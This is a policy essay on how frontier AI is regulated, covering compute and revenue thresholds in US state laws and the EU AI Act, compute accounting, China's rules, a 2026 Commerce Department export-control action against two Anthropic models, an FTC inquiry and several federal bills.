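The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the disclosure approach, arguing that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour and that disclosure will produce the information needed to write better rules. That is a good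 reason to begin with open duties but a weaker one to keep them for long, and it depends on legislators revisiting the law once they have the information.

### Who can change the numbers

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, as a presumption |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
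| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who can change the thresholds | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature | Commission |
| Scheduled review | Yearly review of definitions, from 2027 | Yearly report that may suggest changes, from 2028 | Yearly report that may suggest changes, from 2029 | Evaluation by 2029, then every four years |
| Expiry date | None | None | None | None |

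California considered letting officials update its definitions. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a new board change which models the bill covered. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill's supporters removed that power to address opponents' objections. They also dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

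The law still requires the state's Department of Technology to report each year on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer determine before training starts whether the law will apply. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until June 1, 2026. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no end date for the series. The legislature doesn't have to discuss or vote on the recommendations.

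The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), an earlier bill, included a review of definitions, but the law that Illinois passed calls only for a general report with "recommended updates", if any. New York gave more power to its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can add reporting and publication requirements, but nothing in the text lets it change the 10^26 threshold.

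No state set an end date for its frontier AI statute, though Illinois lawmakers use end dates in other laws. SB 315 reprints part of the state's public records law, including a clause on licence-plate cameras that expires on July 1, 2028.

The European Union's AI Act is easier to update. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk, which its provider must assess and reduce. The provider can contest the presumption by showing what the model can and cannot do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. It has told developers that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The Center for Data Innovation, a think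 tank, notes that the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the member states can block such an act but do not have to pass it.

Even so, the threshold has been hard to change. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, and in July 2025 the Commission planned to brief governments on an update, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The review was on an internal list of priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold set in 2023, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming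 test* (2026). An agency with the power to revise a threshold can do so without a new statute, but it still has to decide to act.

### Counting operations

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, used to train it. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

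A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens therefore uses about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the states' threshold and nine times the European one. Training it on 12% more tokens would put it over the states' threshold too. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. If a tenth of this model's parameters were active, training it on the original number of tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

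The estimate covers the main training run, but developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. The state laws count this later work, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan reported industry observers' estimate that later training makes up 10% to 20% of the total, and expected that share to rise. The share can determine whether the laws apply, because they require more than 10^26 operations. If the main run takes 9 × 10^25 operations, the total is exactly 10^26 when that run is 90% of it, which is not enough, but 1.125 × 10^26 when it is 80%, which is.

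The state laws don't settle whether to count computation used to generate training text. Suppose the developer first had another model of the same size write 10^13 tokens of it. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so counting it would add 2 × 10^25 operations and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about restarted runs and failed experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting discarded branches of training and the larger "teacher" models used to train smaller ones, because developers could otherwise leave out much of the computation they used.

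A numerical threshold can therefore still leave choices to whoever applies it. They matter only for models near the threshold, since the answer is obvious for a model at 10^24 or 10^27 operations. A state could also settle these choices with a page of counting rules, which is easier than defining "reasonable" care. Checking the total is a bigger problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

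### How well compute tracks ability

Legislators chose training compute as the trigger because it used to predict a model's ability fairly well. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), a model's error fell predictably as training compute rose, and compute is easy to quantify and depends on a few chip manufacturers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies could afford even one or two frontier training runs a year, so a threshold would not affect anyone else.

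That last advantage is shrinking. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. The compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, a pace that takes them from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. A fixed threshold will therefore cover too many models if it is meant to cover only the most advanced. The $500 million revenue threshold reduces the burden, because a company below it that crosses 10^26 has only the light duties.

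A compute threshold can also miss capable models that needed less training. Developers can improve the data or the design, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives as a reason to use compute only as an initial filter. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, or use more computing power when the model runs so that it can work on a question for longer. Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that progress no longer came mainly from larger initial training runs, with serious consequences for rules that assume it does.

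OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, is an early example. It beat many frontier models at coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used too little compute to reach a threshold of 10^26. Part of their criticism applies less to the state laws. Their paper defines training compute as compute used before reinforcement learning, whereas SB 53, signed two months later, also counts reinforcement learning. But no state law counts the compute a finished model uses when it runs.

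*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds remain useful for selecting models for closer inspection but do not regulate what happens after training. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. A developer that uses ten times as much compute as its rivals probably has a more capable model, but a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

Most technology-specific rules lose relevance over time, as the pen register definition did, but a compute threshold covers more models every year as developers train larger ones. It would cover fewer only if developers began to need less training compute. Ohm's argument about technological sunsets concerns police powers, so it applies here only by analogy. Ohm predicts that when technology changes a law's reach, whoever loses from the change will ask for a new law. In Europe, governments asked for a higher threshold on behalf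 of companies about to cross the existing one. People at risk from a model below the threshold have had no comparable reason to notice that the law doesn't cover it.

### Three drafts and a cheaper model

The choice of trigger matters most when a cheap model matches an expensive one. Suppose one company trains a model of 10^12 parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens, using 1.8 × 10^26 operations. A year later somebody trains a model with a fifth of the parameters on half the tokens, using 1.8 × 10^25, and it does equally well on every test, including tests of whether it can help to make a biological weapon. A legislature could have written its law in three ways:

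- **Compute:** the law applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- **Dangerous capability:** the law applies to any model that can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon.
- **Company spending:** the law applies to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text.

| Trigger | Cheaper model from a company spending $5 billion | Cheaper model from a company spending $150 million | Who decides first |
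|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Not covered | Not covered | The developer, by counting operations |
| Dangerous capability | Covered, once somebody shows the capability | Covered, once somebody shows the capability | Whoever runs the tests, usually the developer |
| Company spending | Covered | Not covered | The company's accountants |

The compute draft is the clearest, because a developer can work out in advance whether the law will apply and a court has little to interpret. But it doesn't cover the model trained with less compute, and companies have strong commercial reasons to train such models even if they aren't trying to evade the law. The European threshold of 10^25 operations would cover this model, which used nearly twice that amount, but would miss one trained with half this model's compute.

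The state laws are slightly better than the plain compute draft if the $5 billion company made both models. The first model would already make it a large frontier developer, so it would need a framework and could not legally mislead the public about its compliance with that framework. But the framework would have to cover only frontier models, and the company would not have to publish a report on the cheaper model.

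New York's original text also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* adds that the computing cost had to exceed $5 million. The distillation clause worked like the open-ended phrase in the Video Privacy Protection Act. New York dropped the clause when it aligned its definitions with California's, which made the states' laws more uniform but removed a way to cover some cheaper models.

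**The capability draft** describes the danger itself, so it covers the cheaper model regardless of who made it or how they trained it. It would be the best draft if capabilities were as easy to measure as noise, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that they are not. Experts disagree about which tests are meaningful, and a capability may appear during training, when it is hardest to assess. The law would also apply only after someone had found the danger, which gives developers a reason not to look for it. A legislature could require testing, but it would then have to decide which models to test, and the obvious way to choose them is by compute.

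A statute could also give the decision to someone other than the developer, as the European Union does by letting the Commission designate a model. Greenberg proposed this kind of open delegation for copyright. Whoever decides needs enough staff and information to test models that companies may not have released.

The spending draft applies its trigger to the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this approach because large developers change more slowly than their models, and because some risks don't come from any one model. For example, a developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Their approach also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because a company could report on all its models at regular intervals.

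Companies might try to evade the spending threshold by dividing their research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts can already treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. They are probably right about subsidiaries. A company can more easily argue about which spending counts, because their sample text gives an exact dollar figure but a less exact description of the research. It covers research on "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" that aims at broad, humanlike reasoning. A company with a large research budget would have to decide how much of its work on chips, robots or search engines fits that description.

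The harder objection is that the draft with a spending trigger does not cover the cheaper model if a small company makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to many developers, and say they have no "very good answer" for systems behind the frontier. They expect that rules on the largest companies will still be necessary then, but not sufficient. The California Legislature accepted the same gap when it passed SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

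The states set their thresholds by revenue rather than spending, which creates a different gap. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and trained a model above 10^26 operations, but has not started selling anything, counts as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no safety framework. New York's first version would have covered it, because it applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment that replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. Revenue is easier to verify, but research spending is a better indication of what a company may be about to build.

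No type of trigger forces the legislature to revisit the statute. Dollar figures go out of date as spending rises, much as compute figures do, and a capability trigger can last so long that nobody has a reason to reopen it. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) agree that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete, but treat updating them as an ordinary task of government. The record of other technology laws suggests that legislators should schedule that task. California's yearly review would be stronger if the compute threshold lapsed after three years unless the legislature confirmed or replaced it. The revenue threshold would stay in place so that the largest developers remained covered in the meantime.

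### China's narrow rules

China has regulated AI through a series of rules, each aimed at one kind of service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, is the main author and issues the rules jointly with other government departments.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and to register algorithms that could influence public opinion. The regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic text, images, audio and video, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect in January 2023. They require labels on content that might mislead the public, and consent from people whose faces or voices a service edits. The regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final "interim" measures took effect that August.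 More detailed labelling rules took effect in September 2025.

This is much faster than any American legislature has moved, and the regulator also changed course quickly. The April draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. After public comments, the regulator instead required them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality.

China's newer rules mostly add to the older ones instead of replacing them. The 2023 interim measures require companies to register under the recommendation rules and label content under the deep synthesis rules, so the provider of a public chatbot may have to comply with all three. Although the 2023 measures are called interim, they have no expiry date. China is therefore a good example of frequent, specific rulemaking, but not of rules that expire.

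It also gives only limited support to the idea that legislatures should write specific laws, because a regulator wrote these rules without needing a parliamentary vote. The rules are closer to Casey and Lemley's suggestion that regulators should write any definitions and treat them as short-term.

Like the American laws, the Chinese measures pair a specific subject with open duties. Generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values", a phrase that gives little advance guidance. In California the developer is the first to decide what its open duties require, whereas the Chinese regulator that enforces the rules also controls online speech, so it has its own interest in reading them broadly. Ohm had the same worry about the Justice Department and surveillance law, but the Chinese rules already name the technology, and this has not limited the regulator's discretion over what people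 may publish with it.

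## Broad existing powers and new federal bills on frontier AI

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, although Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI. The department relied on a 2018 export-control act that doesn't mention AI models. The episode tests the critics' claim that broad laws let officials make policy without a vote.

### The June 12 letter

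Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 was especially good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic intended it for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own non-citizen employees, could have either model. Anthropic couldn't sort customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

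Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the president to run a process involving several departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. In the text that FindLaw publishes, the Commerce Secretary must then control exports of those technologies, and may do so provisionally by informing a person that they need a licence. The second is a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which lets the bureau require a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in listed countries such as China.

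To cover the two models, the department had to read these texts in three new ways:

1. It treated an AI model as controlled "technology". The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, and the letter didn't identify what the models were necessary for. The regulations do include the word "models" in their definition, but it has been there since at least 1996.
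2. It treated use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. A bill then pending in Congress would have given the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau had none.
3. It used a risk from a few countries' intelligence services to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

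The second reading matters most to other companies. Suppose an engineer in Toronto sends a question to a model running on a computer in Virginia. The engineer gets an answer but never has a copy of the model. One could call that an export or compare it to a phone call to a consultant, and whether a large part of the cloud-computing industry needs licences depends on that choice.

The procedure was also in doubt. The act allows provisional controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", meaning through the process involving several departments, which must include a period for public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, because other departments review licence applications, not letters of this kind. His explanation covers who had to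 approve the letter, but not whether the government had first identified such models as an emerging technology.

### Reasons and review

The department didn't publish the letter, and its stated concern became known because Reuters obtained a copy, as Kim (2026) reported in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. The concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Kessler said the department had assessed the risk itself, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the department sent the letter.

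In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said officials had described, only orally, a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could do the same. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. Outsiders could not tell who was right without the assessment behind the letter.

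Courts had little room to find out, because the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that makes agencies seek comments on new rules and lets people challenge agency action in court. A judge could still hear a claim that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a software company that had built its product on Fable 5, made the second kind of claim on June 23.

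The court never decided the claim. On June 26 the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 controls, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Legion then dropped the suit, its lawyers at Spencer Fane report in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

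In a separate dispute, a court did review the administration's decision. In February and March the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The government had to submit the record behind that decision, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls that record "slim". Judge Rita Lin held the designation unlawful, partly because the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with a company it called a saboteur, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But her ruling came about six months after the designation. The export controls lasted 18 days, so a lawsuit against them would have been too slow unless a judge had suspended them at once.

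The critics' claim is therefore only partly right about this case. Congress voted in 2018 for provisional controls, notice to individual companies and very limited review. But it didn't vote on whether an answer from an AI model is an export, or on how dangerous a model must be before the government can take it away from its users. The department decided both questions in a letter to one company.

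### A voluntary order with a power behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. Under its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to set the level of hacking ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

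According to Lawfare, that disclaimer came out of a dispute over whether a voluntary system would stay voluntary. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access. Shortly before the June 12 letter, Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a new law or an existing statutory power, which the order did not invoke. But the disclaimer limited only its own section of the order, and another clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department then used.

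Asked in July whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch on July 8. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank with different politics, also describes the result as licensing in practice.

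The description fits how the system worked that summer, though it is hard to know how much of OpenAI's cooperation came from fear. OpenAI had promised early access within days of the order's signing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised the order as balanced.

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but has kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to read it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it apparently leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Excluding them is a large policy choice, and Congress had no part in it.

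A developer can work out whether a model will cross the compute threshold in the state laws, but it has to ask the government whether the order covers a model. Tech Policy Press suggests that either kind of trigger can serve as a first screen if regulators also test for dangerous abilities, watch for changes after training and can update their criteria. Secrecy may keep foreign governments from learning which abilities worry the National Security Agency, but it also prevents voters from judging whether the agency's criteria are sensible.

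The executive added further to these arrangements in early December, when a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The audit requirement that the Illinois legislature had debated and voted on doesn't begin until 2028.

### What the existing power was good for

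The best defence of the June letter is that the department could send it three days after the models launched. If Fable 5 really had given hostile intelligence services a new way to break into computers, waiting for Congress would have been reckless. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

The department also had precedent for using a private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment, and often follows them with public rules. It also suggests that, without broader AI safety rules, the department may have had no other option. Mayer Brown doubts the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave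 the government a factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence.

But to move quickly, the department needed only the power to act first. It could have stopped access on June 12 and explained itself on June 19. It could still have published a control with technical criteria that applied to every developer, and the export regulations have a special holding category for such controls. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that major policy was increasingly reaching companies through private letters rather than rules that apply equally to everyone.

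If the 2018 act had listed particular technologies, the department would have had no power over the two models unless Congress had thought of them eight years in advance. Better procedure would have had much smaller drawbacks than a narrower statute. The letter had no end date and applied until another replaced it. Congress could keep the broad wording but make each such order lapse after, say, 30 days unless the department published its reasons and renewed it. The Center for American Progress, which accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, proposes something similar: a power to restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

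### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used a law at least as broad, which gives it power over "unfair or deceptive" practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

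Both halves of the phrase can apply to AI, though neither mentions it. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use may be deceiving its customers. Unfairness is harder to apply. Congress has defined an unfair practice as one that causes substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which the benefits do not outweigh. To apply that test to a chatbot that sometimes helps a criminal, the commission would have to decide, without guidance from any statute, how much harm is acceptable in return for a useful product. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could force changes in how it designs its models, so an old consumer law could set design standards for a technology that Congress has not regulated.

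But the FTC has to go through more steps than the Commerce Department did. It began by collecting evidence, and a company that objects to a demand can make the FTC go to court to enforce it. To order a company to change its conduct against its will, the FTC has to prove a violation, and the company can appeal. The FTC's law is no more specific than the export act, but it gives the company a chance to respond before the government acts. That process would have been too slow on June 12 if the danger was as urgent as the department believed.

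### Three bills and the standards they leave open

By December 4, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills written for frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues note that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
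|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What release depends on | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | The regulator's approval | Meeting government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can still block a model |
| Status | Revised bill | New Senate bill | Discussion draft |

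All three bills are specific about their subject but leave the hardest question, how dangerous a model may be, to others. They differ mainly in who decides. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would have a regulator decide for each model, which would give the administration's informal practice a legal basis. The FRONTIER Act would leave more of the decision to developers and the organisations that check them. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the Act's original version, in which duties such as audits and incident reports varied with the developer's size.

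The SAFE AI Act delegates most openly. Besides setting safety standards, CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. Congress would leave the size of those limits to CAISI. Suppose a company used 10^26 operations to train its largest model this year. If CAISI let that figure double each year, the company could use 4 × 10^26 operations in two years. If CAISI let it quadruple each year, the company could use 1.6 × 10^27, four times as much. The statute would allow either rule, and the choice between them might determine whether the company can build its next model at all.

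Even so, this would be a different kind of delegation from the one in June. Congress would have decided that the government may restrict AI models and chosen the agency to do it, and under *Loper Bright* courts still respect such an express grant of authority. Many supporters of regulation want this kind of delegation. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards, but they didn't ask Congress to write the standards itself.

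Under the discussion draft, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Until the standards existed, the Secretary would have to judge danger without them, much as Lutnick did.

A specific law can also narrow a power the government already has. In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Whether that counts against the draft depends on how one judges the June letter. A law that required the government to show evidence before blocking a model would be harder to use, partly by design.

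None of the three bills has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, with one Republican supporting it.

### A ban defined by traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would leave less to a regulator. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a "precursor" trait listed in the bill, and it would pause development of advanced AI. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI systems.

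Each trait in a list can be as broad as any neutral standard, even if the list looks precise. Suppose a statute banned every system "able to improve the software used to train AI". The drafter may have in mind a machine that redesigns itself without help, but the words also cover a coding assistant that makes a training program run 2% faster. The drafter could add "without human involvement", but then somebody would have to decide whether an engineer who glances at the result and clicks a button is involved.

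The objection is strongest if the bill is meant to stop a future superintelligence and leave current products alone, because a definition that covers current products is then too broad. But the bill would also pause advanced AI development, and a legislator who thinks present systems are already too close to the danger may want the ban to cover some of them. That legislator would think the definition works as intended, and would disagree with *Reason* about policy more than drafting.

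In November Casar made it a priority for the next Congress to pass a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Congress would still have to decide how much AI involvement to prohibit, because companies already use AI tools to help develop new models. It could set a fixed limit, such as a maximum share of research that AI may do unsupervised, but would then have to explain how to measure that share. The SAFE AI Act would instead let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and work out the levels later.
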